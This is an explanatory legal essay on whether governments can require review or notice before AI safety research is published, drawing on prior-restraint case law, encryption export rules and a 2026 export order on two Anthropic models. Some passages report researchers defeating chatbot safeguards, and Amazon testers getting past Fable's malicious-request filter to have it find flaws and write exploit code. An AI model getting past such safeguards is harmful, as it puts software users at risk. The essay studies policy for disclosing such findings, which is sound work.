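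The judges also tolerated wording that Greene might have rejected, such as a requirement that Defense Department staff submit official information on "subjects of significant concern" to the department. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit compared the process to a funnel: authors submit a great deal, but reviewers may remove only classified or otherwise protected information, and a fact usually either has that status or doesn't. Reviewers of AI papers would have no list of protected information to work from unless Congress or an agency first drew one up.

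University and company researchers differ from Snepp mainly in where their knowledge comes from. Snepp learned secrets because the government trusted him with them, and he had promised to let it check what he wrote. A researcher who discovers that a chatbot's safeguard fails usually hasn't relied on government information or promised the government a review. The researcher's employer may well require review, but the First Amendment does not restrict private employers. A company's right to stop its staff from publishing therefore does not give a public authority the same right.

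Someone at an AI company who accepts a security clearance to work with the NSA, or an outside cryptographer who signs a secrecy agreement before an official briefing, may be bound much as Snepp was. Someone who finds the same weakness independently would not be. Congress probably could not close this gap by requiring every AI researcher to sign an agreement, because the judges in both cases stressed that the officials had signed voluntarily.

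### Could an AI finding meet the test?

Mark and Scher expect courts to accept limits on models more readily than limits on research because the two would be different kinds of prior restraint. Classifying research would be a "classic" prior restraint, an outright ban on private speech that has to meet Stewart's test. Licensing models would be an "administrative" one, which could survive if officials follow clear standards, decide promptly, bear the burden of justifying a refusal, and are subject to court review. A judge might also see safety tests as regulating what a product does rather than what people say.

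Even if a judge decided that model licensing restricted speech because of its content, Mark and Scher think the government could rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case the Supreme Court let Congress prohibit an American group from teaching conflict resolution to organisations designated as terrorist, without proof that those organisations were about to attack the United States. The harm could be uncertain and distant, which would not justify a classic prior restraint.

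A board that cleared AI papers one at a time would not fit neatly into either category. It would be a licensing scheme in form, but it would decide which scientific findings people may read. Greene applied the strong presumption against prior restraints to this kind of case-by-case procedure, and other judges would probably do the same.

Some AI papers would come much closer to meeting the test than others. Working instructions for breaking into the controls of a city's water supply, published before the operator could repair them, would resemble the sailing date of a troop ship. The victims are identifiable, the harm could follow within days, and an attacker would need little else. A prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguard is further from meeting the test. It does harm only if a reader uses it to get something dangerous that isn't available elsewhere, and acts before the company repairs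 the fault. The harm from publishing a cheaper way to train models might depend on years of further work by many people.

For the training method, the government would cite Warren's view that speeding up a dangerous project is itself an immediate harm. His comparison of the two possible mistakes would help the government even more, because it can justify an order against an unlikely disaster if the disaster would be bad enough. If judges adopted that reasoning for AI, the government could stop almost any paper on making AI more capable by persuading them that there was even a small risk of human extinction. Brennan and Stewart required near certainty, however great the feared harm. Most judges would probably prefer their approach, since Warren's sets no minimum probability of harm. Although Mark and Scher want governments to restrict dangerous AI, they find no clear precedent for a prior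 restraint based on speculative risks, "even existential ones".

Writing in 2025, they added that Warren had evidence of what a hydrogen bomb does, whereas nobody had yet shown that AI could cause comparable destruction. The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding would give the government a more concrete case. If a researcher at one of the companies tried to publish the method, officials could point to a specific finding that British experts had confirmed, and to vulnerable systems still in use. But the companies have said publicly that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, and the researcher's lawyers would quote them. An injunction might also have to last for years, until most organisations had changed their encryption.

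A narrow statute would improve the government's chances. White left that possibility open in 1971, and Warren called the Atomic Energy Act the most vital difference between his case and the Pentagon Papers case. A statute on AI would probably have to name particular kinds of findings and require evidence about each paper to survive in court. A general power to stop "dangerous" research would be open to the same objection as the clause in Stanford's contract.

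### The European standard

The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind 46 countries including Britain and every member of the European Union, is more flexible than American courts. The European Convention on Human Rights allows limits on expression that have a basis in law, serve an accepted aim such as national security, and are necessary in a democratic society. The court has held that the Convention does not prohibit prior restraints, but that their dangers call for the most careful scrutiny, especially where delay would make news worthless. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), it considered orders that had stopped two newspapers from reporting the allegations in *Spycatcher*, the memoir of a former British intelligence officer. It accepted the orders until the book appeared in the United States in July 1987, but not afterwards, because the contents were no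 longer secret. A European government could therefore defend a narrow review rule for AI papers more easily than an American one. It would still have to show that the rule was clear and proportionate and that authors could challenge a refusal quickly. Its case for blocking a particular paper would also weaken as soon as somebody published the same finding abroad.

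## How courts and regulators treat rules that require only notice

Judges have been wary of rules that require only notice, even though such rules seem to avoid the main objection to censorship because they give nobody the power to refuse permission. The recipient may use the notice to seek an injunction, and even a simple form can stop people from speaking anonymously or spontaneously. No court seems to have ruled on a law that required only notice of scientific papers. The closest cases involve newspapers, drug companies, union organisers and Jehovah's Witnesses.

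### Warning people before exposing their private lives

On March 30, 2008, the *News of the World*, a British Sunday newspaper, reported on its front page that Max Mosley, the president of motor racing's governing body, had taken part in a "Nazi orgy" with prostitutes. One participant had secretly filmed it for money. People watched the footage on the paper's website more than 1.4 million times in two days.

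Mosley asked the High Court in London to keep the footage off the website. The judge, David Eady, refused because anyone could already find it elsewhere. In July he ruled that the paper had breached Mosley's privacy, finding no Nazi theme and therefore no public interest in the story. He awarded Mosley £60,000 in damages, and Mosley also recovered about £420,000 in legal costs. But Mosley had wanted a chance to stop the story before it appeared. The editor admitted in court that he had given no warning partly because he feared an injunction.

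In *Mosley v. the United Kingdom* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether Britain had violated Mosley's right to respect for his private life by not requiring newspapers to warn people before publishing private details about them. Mosley wanted an advance notice rule backed by criminal or regulatory penalties.

The British government replied that such a rule would inevitably lead to more temporary injunctions. A group of press-freedom organisations told the court that fighting an injunction could cost a newspaper £10,000 even if it won, and £60,000 if it lost. Newspapers couldn't afford to fight every case, so they would drop some stories that a judge would have let them print. On this view, the chilling effect comes mainly from the lawsuits that notice makes possible, rather than the effort of giving notice.

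The court rejected the common objection that the rule would be too vague. It thought that journalists understood "private life" well enough to know when they would have to give notice, and that a law could define who had to comply. It saw more problems with exceptions and penalties.

Everyone, including Mosley, accepted that the rule would need an exception for stories in the public interest, since a warning might, for example, lead a guilty person to destroy evidence. The court thought a journalist's reasonable belief in a public interest would have to be enough, even if a judge later disagreed, because a narrow exception would deter too much reporting. But with an exception that broad, the rule might not have helped Mosley. The reporter and editor believed, however carelessly, that there was a Nazi theme, so they would probably have relied on the exception and published without warning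 him.

Penalties were a bigger problem. The *News of the World* had risked paying damages to avoid an injunction, and could have treated a moderate fine as one more cost. A fine large enough to change its behaviour, or a criminal conviction, would also frighten journalists who investigate politicians. The court warned that such penalties might themselves violate the right to free expression.

The judges held unanimously that human rights law does not require countries to adopt a rule like the one Mosley wanted. They gave Britain wide discretion, partly because a parliamentary committee had recently considered and rejected the idea, and partly because Mosley couldn't name a single country that had such a rule. They did not decide whether adopting one would violate free expression, so a European parliament could still try, provided it took the warning about penalties seriously. Tomlinson (2011),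 in *Case Law*, a barrister's commentary written on the day of the judgment, points out that the code for British broadcasters already contained, in effect, a duty to notify, and that a statutory press regulator could impose a similar one. The British government had told the court that the broadcasting rule was significantly different.

The penalty problem might be less severe for AI research. The newspaper avoided giving notice because Mosley could have used it to stop the story. A researcher has little reason to hide a paper from the company behind a faulty chatbot if the company can only repair the fault, and in that case a small penalty may be enough. But if the company can use the notice to go to court, perhaps by claiming that the paper reveals trade secrets, the researcher has much the same reason to avoid giving notice as the newspaper did.

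The court also said that prior restraints are easier to justify when publication is not urgent and the material makes no obvious contribution to public debate. A paper on a failed safeguard usually contributes to public debate, but it can often wait a few weeks.

### Sixty days' notice to a drug regulator

American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for any purpose, including "off-label" uses that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has never assessed, but the drug's manufacturer may not promote it for those uses. In 1997 Congress set conditions under which manufacturers could send doctors independent journal articles about off-label uses. A manufacturer had to send the FDA the article 60 days before distributing it, along with any trial data it held on the safety or effectiveness of the off-label use.

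This resembles notice with a waiting period, but the law didn't stop there. A company also had to:

- apply for approval of the new use, promise to apply within a set time, or obtain an exemption
- send the article unabridged, with a prominent statement that the FDA had not approved the use, a list of other articles about it, and details of who had paid for the research
- report to the FDA twice a year on which articles it had sent and to what kinds of recipient.

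According to the statute's text on Louisiana State University's website, the FDA could make a company add material for balance, including a statement written by the agency. It could also order the company to stop distributing an article if the company had broken the conditions, or if later data suggested that the use was ineffective or dangerous.

The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that campaigns for free enterprise, challenged these restrictions on behalf of doctors who wanted to receive the articles. In *Washington Legal Foundation v. Henney* (1999), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia declared the 1997 provisions unconstitutional. The government had argued that the provisions needed no First Amendment scrutiny because they permitted speech. Judge Royce Lamberth called this argument preposterous, since Americans don't need permission to say truthful things about lawful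 activities.

Lamberth treated the articles as commercial speech when a manufacturer sent them out. Commercial speech is mainly advertising and other efforts to sell something, and the First Amendment protects it less strongly than political or scientific debate. He applied the usual test, from *Central Hudson* (1980). If the speech is lawful and not misleading, the government must show that it has a substantial interest, that the rule directly advances it, and that the rule does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

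Lamberth found that the articles were not inherently misleading. The FDA did not object when doctors exchanged the same articles, or when a company sent one to a doctor who had asked for it. The agency's wish to give doctors balanced information was not a substantial interest, because the government may not keep truthful information from people, especially trained professionals, on the assumption that they will misuse it. The government did have a substantial interest in making companies apply for approval. But only the requirement to apply, which Lamberth called "a kind of constitutional blackmail", advanced that interest directly, and the government had other ways to achieve it, such as fining companies that failed to apply.

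The judge never examined the 60-day advance copy requirement separately. He struck it down along with the other conditions, so the ruling provides little evidence about whether he would have upheld a rule that required only notice. His reasoning suggests that a judge would find it paternalistic for an agency to demand advance copies of AI papers to stop readers from misunderstanding them. It also suggests that an agency would have a better case if it wanted to give a company time to repair a fault, because it would be protecting the public from attackers.

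The ruling lasted less than seven months. On appeal, the government said the 1997 provisions only created a safe harbour, under which the FDA would not use the article as evidence of illegal promotion if a company met certain conditions. A company that ignored the conditions would break no new law, but would risk enforcement under existing law. The foundation replied that, on this reading, it no longer objected to the provisions. In *Washington Legal Foundation v. Henney* (2000), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed the appeal and vacated Lamberth's ruling on the statute, but said it was not criticising his reasoning.

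The foundation then asked Lamberth to enforce what remained of his order, but he found that none of it was still in effect. That November, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, he complained that the constitutional question was still "100% unresolved" after six years. The provisions expired in 2006. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Guidance Regarding the Promotion of Off-Label Uses of Drugs* describes guidance the FDA issued in 2009 that seemingly created a similar safe harbour.

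The foundation opposed the 60-day notice when it understood the notice to be a condition for speaking, but accepted it as a requirement for optional protection. A legislature could offer AI researchers the same choice. Those who told a company about a fault and waited 60 days would be protected from lawsuits over how they had tested its product, and those who published immediately would keep their existing rights.

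An offer of immunity in exchange for notice helps only people who are at legal risk under existing law, so accepting it is not fully voluntary. A drug company that stayed outside the safe harbour risked prosecution. If Congress first made it easier to sue researchers for testing a chatbot without permission, and then offered immunity to those who gave notice, many would feel they had no choice.

### Registering before speaking

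The Supreme Court has been stricter about notice rules that apply to people who are not selling anything. Texas once required union organisers to register their names, union affiliations and credentials with a state official and obtain a card before asking anyone to join a union. In 1943 R. J. Thomas, the president of the United Auto Workers, tested the law by addressing a rally without a card, although a state court had ordered him not to recruit members there. That court fined him and sentenced him to jail for contempt.

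In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment against Thomas by five votes to four, holding that the First Amendment does not allow a state to require people to register before giving a public speech to seek support for a lawful movement. The majority called the Texas law, as applied to Thomas, a "previous restraint", even though getting a registration card was largely a formality.

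The village of Stratton, Ohio, had a similar rule for people who went door to door to promote a cause. They needed a free permit from the mayor's office, available to anyone who filled out a form with details such as their name, home address and cause. Canvassing without a permit was a crime. Jehovah's Witnesses, who regard preaching door to door as a religious duty, refused to apply.

In *Watchtower Bible & Tract Society of New York v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that a village could not require Jehovah's Witnesses and other people promoting causes to get a permit before going door to door. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that canvassers would lose their anonymity and that some people would stay silent rather than ask an official for permission to speak. The rule also prevented people from canvassing on impulse. A resident who decided at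 the weekend to urge a neighbour to vote against the mayor would first have needed a permit from the mayor's office. The village said it wanted to prevent fraud and crime, but Stevens doubted that the lack of a permit would stop a criminal from knocking on a door. He suggested that the village might have been able to defend a narrower rule for salespeople and fundraisers.

His objections would apply to some safety disclosures. An engineer can't reveal her employer's failures anonymously if she has to sign a notice first. A researcher who discovers on a Saturday that attackers are already exploiting a flaw may need to warn the public that evening. A notice rule for AI papers could avoid these problems by accepting anonymous notices and letting authors publish immediately in an emergency.

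Earlier that year, the Supreme Court had upheld a rule that looked more restrictive. According to MTSU's *Thomas v. Chicago Park District*, Chicago required a permit for park events of more than 50 people, and officials could refuse one. Applicants who wanted to hold rallies for legalising marijuana argued that the city had to follow the safeguards *Freedman* had set for film censors.

In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld a permit requirement for events in Chicago's parks. The park district could refuse a permit on any of 13 grounds, none of which concerned what people planned to say. Officials had 28 days to process an application and had to explain a refusal, which the applicant could appeal.

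The Supreme Court upheld Chicago's permit rule for park events even though officials could refuse a permit, and struck down Stratton's permit rule for door-to-door advocacy even though officials there apparently could not. Both rules applied regardless of content, so ignoring content was not enough by itself to make a rule lawful. Chicago also had a practical reason to require advance notice, because two crowds cannot use the same lawn at the same time. Any number of papers can appear online on the same day, so the government would need a different reason to require notice of them. The most likely reason is that a paper's contents are dangerous, which is a judgment about content that Chicago's officials did not have to make.

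### Notice as compelled speech

A notice rule also forces people to say something, which the First Amendment restricts. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards that American judges use. The default is strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Rules rarely survive it. For commercial speech, judges may apply the *Central Hudson* test. The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements. It covers disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome, and most rules that qualify survive.

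The main AI case so far concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there was, and whether it included personal information or copyrighted work. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued on December 29, 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. The first summaries were due on January 1, 2026.

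On March 4, 2026, Jesus Bernal, a federal judge in California, refused to suspend the state's AI training disclosure law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. He found that the law probably regulated commercial speech because the training summaries would help customers choose between models. For example, someone who wants medical answers might like to know whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI argued that California was trying to influence its models' political views, but Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this.

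The judge was inclined to think that the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. Under *Central Hudson*, he thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to win, which a company must do before a judge will suspend a law.

Bernal also rejected the claim that the law was too vague. The phrase "high-level summary" might be unclear by itself, but the law follows it with a precise list of topics. The vaguely worded clause in Stanford's heart-pump contract had no such list.

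xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and in May called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, took California's side. In a brief that it describes in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute argued for a relaxed standard when a law helps people get accurate information about commercial products.

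The judges heard the case on November 18. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that they seemed sceptical of xAI's arguments and cited recent decisions in which their court had upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. They had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*), and the law remained in force. Even if xAI loses this appeal, it can continue its lawsuit.

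The same court has blocked other disclosure laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit sided with a social media platform's owner against a California law requiring platforms to report how they moderate content. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that the judges applied strict scrutiny because companies would have had to address politically contested subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. The court also blocked a requirement that companies report on the risks their online services pose to children, because they would have had to give opinions about what is harmful. That law kept the reports confidential but let the state attorney general demand them, so sending a notice only to an agency may not be enough to satisfy a court.

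Courts have also struck down compulsory cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts rather than judgments. A notice that gives a paper's title, the product it concerns and the planned publication date would follow this advice. Requiring authors to rate the danger of their own findings would go against it, since researchers often disagree about how dangerous a finding is.

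Even a form that asks only for facts could be harder to defend in court when it covers research rather than products. Bernal applied a more lenient standard because xAI offers its models to customers, who can compare them with rival products. A student who publishes a paper on a chatbot's faults usually has nothing to sell, so a judge might apply strict scrutiny to the same form. California's success so far supports laws that make AI companies report faults in their own products, but it gives much less support to a reporting duty for everyone who writes about those products.

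### How these cases would affect a notice rule for AI papers

A rule for AI papers would be easiest to defend in court if it did not delay publication. Authors could send a copy to an agency on the day they published, much as US export rules require of people who publish some kinds of encryption code. But companies would then have no time to fix a flaw before it became public.

A waiting period gives them that time, but American judges would probably treat a fixed wait as a prior restraint, because while it lasts it stops publication as completely as a refusal would. A 60-day wait for every paper on AI would be harder to justify than a short wait that applied only to papers containing a working attack on a product in use and ended as soon as the company repaired the fault.

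What the recipient may do with the notice also matters. Besides suing, an AI company could cut off the author's access to its models or complain to the author's university. An agency could pass the paper to intelligence officers who would like to use the flaw. A legislature could let recipients use a notice only to repair the flaw and warn people at risk. Companies might object that this took away their right to enforce contracts and protect trade secrets, but without a limit of this kind, authors would have good reason to publish first and accept the penalty.

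No single penalty would suit every author. A $50,000 fine could end a student's career but would hardly affect a large AI company. Linking the fine to income would help with the problem the European court identified, and withholding a grant or a conference publication might be enough for academics. But a mild penalty would probably not keep US courts from striking down the rule. In *Watchtower*, Stevens objected to making people apply at all, and paid little attention to how severely the village punished those who didn't.

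The hardest choice is which papers should require notice. A rule that covered only "dangerous" findings would be as vague as the clause in Stanford's contract, and it would depend on content. A rule that covered every paper on AI would be clearer and closer to content-neutral, but a judge could ask why officials needed to see all the harmless ones. A duty on anyone who has defeated the safeguards of a product with more than, say, a million users would avoid some of these problems, because it depends mostly on what the researcher did. Researchers could easily tell whether it applied to them. But it would miss dangerous findings that involve no product, such as a weakness in the mathematics behind widely used encryption.

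## Rules on code and models published with research

AI researchers often publish code with a paper, and sometimes a trained model. People can run software as well as read it, so governments have claimed more power over it than over papers. Until 2000, Americans generally needed an export license to post encryption code online. After that, an email to the government was usually enough. This email requirement is the closest thing to a working notice rule for technical publication. The government adopted it while defending a lawsuit that a graduate student had brought.

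### The Bernstein case

US export rules covered encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short string that can't be turned back into the input. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, thought this distinction was absurd because a programmer could easily build an encryption system around a hash function. He wrote an encryption program, Snuffle, to show how. Its human-readable source code filled less than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it couldn't encrypt anything until somebody added one.

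Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish his work. Officials replied that Snuffle was a munition. He would need a license to export the code, a version of it in plain English, and even his academic paper about the method. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department said that its rules did not restrict the paper after all. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* traces what happened next:

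1. In April 1996 Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal judge in San Francisco, refused to dismiss the case and held that source code is speech under the First Amendment.
2. In December 1996 she ruled that the State Department's licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. At about the same time, President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, which issued licensing rules of its own.
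3. In August 1997 Patel struck down the Commerce rules too, but her order did not take effect while the government appealed.
4. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld her decision by two votes to one.
5. In September 1999 the court's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel. Their order, the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), withdrew the May opinion without giving a reason.
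6. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the Commerce Department dropped the license requirement for most public source code. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Patel in April.
7. Bernstein challenged the new rules as well. Patel dismissed the case in July 2003 because he lacked standing, the right to bring it.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), so it binds no court, but the judges' disagreement is still useful. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote for the majority that officials could refuse a license whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which was hardly a limit. The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. No court could review a final refusal. The rules therefore failed two of the three conditions that the Supreme Court had set for film censors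 in *Freedman*, and Fletcher did not need to decide whether the third applied. The government did not claim that publishing Snuffle would cause the immediate danger that might have justified a restraint.

The government argued instead that it was regulating what code does, not what it expresses. Fletcher answered that a computer can't run source code until somebody translates it into machine instructions, and that cryptographers use code to explain their ideas precisely, as economists use graphs. She added that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not let the government censor speech. Her example now applies to AI research, where a prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards is usually ordinary English that also controls a machine. If text could lose constitutional protection just because it can control a machine, a prompt printed in a paper could lose it,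 even though the prompt may be the paper's most sensitive sentence.

Judge Thomas Nelson disagreed. He thought most people who obtain encryption code want to use it rather than discuss it, so exporting it is more like supplying a tool than speaking. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules violated his own rights as an academic, but would not have struck them down for everyone.

The majority did not hold that all software is speech, and it expressed no opinion on object code, the translated form that a computer runs. Trained AI models consist mostly of long lists of numbers that nobody can read as they would read source code, so under Fletcher's reasoning an author who posts the code for an experiment would have a better claim than one who posts a model.

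### Junger v. Daley

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that its export licensing rules covered four of his five programs. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code without a license, but might need one for the same chapter in electronic form. A district judge upheld the rules, reasoning that encryption code is mainly functional.

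In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a Sixth Circuit panel unanimously reversed that decision. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. They held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code can do when deciding how far the government may regulate it. National security could sometimes outweigh the author's interest, but the government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would directly reduce it. The panel didn't decide whether the encryption rules met this test, and sent the case back because the Commerce Department had changed them.

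Fletcher had found the licensing scheme invalid regardless of what Snuffle could do, because the scheme gave officials too much discretion and set too few deadlines. Under the Sixth Circuit's approach, the government might still win by proving that the code is dangerous. Only the Sixth Circuit's opinion remains in force. A US agency that wanted to restrict attack code published with an AI paper could cite that opinion to argue for a more lenient standard than the near certainty of harm that Justice Stewart required in the Pentagon Papers case. The agency would still need evidence, and if it imposed a licensing system, the author would argue that the stricter rules on prior restraints applied.

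### An email instead of a license

The Commerce Department wrote its January 2000 rule partly to accommodate open-source software, according to EPIC's *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control*. The rule let anyone post encryption source code without review if they sent the government the web address or a copy by the time they posted it. The voluntary scheme for cryptography papers in the early 1980s had asked authors for manuscripts. The new rule was compulsory and covered software, but it gave officials no chance to request changes before publication.

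| Period | What an American had to do before posting encryption source code online |
|---|---|
| Until late 1996 | Get a license from the State Department |
| Late 1996 to January 2000 | Get a license from the Commerce Department |
| January 2000 to March 2021 | Send the government the web address or a copy |
| Since March 29, 2021 | Usually nothing. Code with "non-standard cryptography" still requires an email |

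Bernstein, by then a professor in Chicago, considered even the email requirement unconstitutional. Representing himself, he described three burdens in *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Reply to Defendants' Opposition* (Bernstein, 2002). First, he and his foreign colleagues changed code too quickly at conferences to give notice of each change. In October 2001 he prepared variants of one program on his way to a conference in Canada, but gave up a plan to work on it there with an Irish colleague. Second, he objected on privacy grounds to telling the government about code he sent in private emails. Third, few of the changes he made to his website required notice, but working out which ones did was burdensome.

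The government replied that the rule didn't cover the program Bernstein had taken to Canada. This may have been correct, but it supports his third complaint, since either an expert in cryptography had misread the rule or officials had failed to make its scope clear. By the government's account, he had held back from a collaboration he was free to pursue.

The Department of Justice's *Defendants' Reply to Plaintiff's Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2002) defended the rule by arguing that officials could not refuse publication. Government lawyers distinguished the rule from the permits for door-to-door preaching that the Supreme Court had rejected in *Watchtower*, arguing that Bernstein was distributing working software that millions of people used. They said that notices helped the NSA learn which encryption its targets might be using, and so break their codes. They cited the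 American victory at Midway in 1942 to show the value of codebreaking, but gave no example of a notice that had helped, explaining that successes in this field are classified. The benefit is plausible, but nobody outside the government can check it.

At a hearing in October 2002, government lawyer Tony Coppolino told Patel that officials did not want researchers at conferences to email them about every change to an algorithm. Patel relied on such assurances when she dismissed the case. She did not decide whether the rule was constitutional, and said Bernstein could return if the government made a concrete threat to enforce it against him. He announced the result in a press release, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003), and promised to return if officials changed their minds.

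The government removed most of the email requirement in 2021, which the law firm Goodwin (2021) welcomed as a subtle but important win for free speech. Under the current text from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), people who publish source code need to send an email only if the code contains "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means proprietary or unpublished methods, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eliminates Most Reporting Requirements for Open Source and Mass Market Encryption*. Mondaq expected the change to save considerable work for companies that often publish open-source software. According to JD Supra, BIS estimated that other changes made at the same time would cut a separate kind of report, on mass-market products, by 60%, but that estimate doesn't cover the source-code emails.

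The narrower rule exempts programmers who use well-known ciphers. This makes sense for an agency that wants to break codes, because those ciphers are already public and a notice that somebody has used one adds little. However, the duty still applies to original work, so a cryptographer who posts code for a new and unpublished cipher may have to email a notice.

### Why the email rule drew little litigation

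Few people besides Bernstein seem to have challenged the email rule in court, probably mainly because it was so easy to obey. An author could send the email and post the code a minute later. The NSA could not use the notice to stop publication, which was the risk that the *News of the World* avoided by not warning Max Mosley. Later versions of the rule also removed public code from export controls once the author had sent the notice, as BIS explains. For most programmers, the rule was much better than having to apply for a license.

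The government also avoided a ruling by backing down whenever it risked losing. It replaced the license requirement before the Ninth Circuit could rehear the case, and then promised not to enforce the most awkward parts of the email rule. People who face no realistic threat of enforcement usually can't challenge a rule in an American court, so the shortage of cases is good evidence that the rule was tolerable in practice, but not that it was constitutional.

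A similar rule for code published with AI papers might burden authors just as little, but making them wait for repairs before publishing would give them a reason to sue. A rule meant to protect users would also need to direct the emails to someone other than the NSA, which wanted them partly to help it break the software.

### The fundamental research exclusion

Export controls can apply to unpublished technical information as well as software, even when nothing leaves the country. A professor in the United States who explains a controlled technology to a foreign student may be making a "deemed export", which can require a license. Most university researchers don't need one because of the fundamental research exclusion.

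The exclusion comes from National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in September 1985. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) describes the directive as still current. Under it, officials who need to control the results of federally funded fundamental research at universities should classify them. They may not restrict how scientists conduct or report unclassified research, except as a statute provides. The Commerce Department's export rules apply a similar idea to technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish, whoever funded the research. Other countries have different rules. In 2012, the Dutch government required an export license for one of the bird flu papers.

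Research qualifies for the exclusion only if scientists in the field ordinarily publish and share such results, and if the researchers have not accepted restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons". Suppose an AI company pays a university laboratory to study the company's safeguards, under a contract that lets the company block publication. By signing, the laboratory may lose the exclusion for that project. If export rules control the technology, the professor might then need a license to discuss the unpublished results with a foreign doctoral student. Universities generally consider it safe to allow a short check for patentable inventions or for confidential data supplied by the sponsor, but not to give the sponsor a right to refuse publication.

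Researchers who try to be careful could lose the exclusion in the same way. If a laboratory voluntarily agreed to let a government agency block publication of its riskier findings, it would have accepted a restriction for national security reasons. It might then face export controls that a less cautious laboratory would avoid by publishing. Whether researchers "accept" a restriction that a statute imposes on them is less clear. A legislature that created a review or notice rule for AI papers would do well to state that researchers who obey it keep the exclusion. Otherwise, the rule could interfere with international research projects that it was never meant to affect.

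Worries about China have increased pressure on the exclusion. In January 2026 the Defense Department announced stronger security measures for the fundamental research it funds, and the Education Department opened a portal where universities report foreign money. In February the chairmen of two congressional committees wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor's work with Chinese researchers. A bill introduced in September 2025, the Protecting American Research and Talent Act, would deny federal money for fundamental research done with certain institutions, including Chinese universities that support their country's defence. Congress did not adopt an amendment to the 2026 defence bill that would have made universities track some researchers after they left their jobs.

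These measures mostly concern whom researchers work with and who pays them. As Mayer Brown describes them, none requires anyone to clear a paper. They could still affect publication indirectly, because Mayer Brown expects more grants to come with security plans and monitoring. If any of those terms limited what researchers may publish, the projects would no longer qualify for the exclusion.

### The June 2026 directive

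On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to the use of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a license to give any foreign national access to them. Fable was a version released to the public with extra safeguards against hacking. The order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

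A safety finding had prompted the order. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that Amazon had found ways past a filter meant to block malicious requests to Fable. Its testers could then get Fable to find individual software flaws and write code demonstrating them. They did not claim to have made it search a huge program for many flaws and build complete attacks, the ability that made Mythos unusual. Stamos said other public models would, without any trick, do what Amazon had asked of Fable. He organised a letter from security experts urging the government to reverse its decision.

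Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds little precedent for the order. The department relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence and on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies. But its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreign customer use software over the internet was not an export if the customer received no code or technology. A bill pending in Congress would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought BIS lacked that authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

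On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. By December the public could use a later version, Fable 5.2, so the government did not keep this line of models off the market for long.

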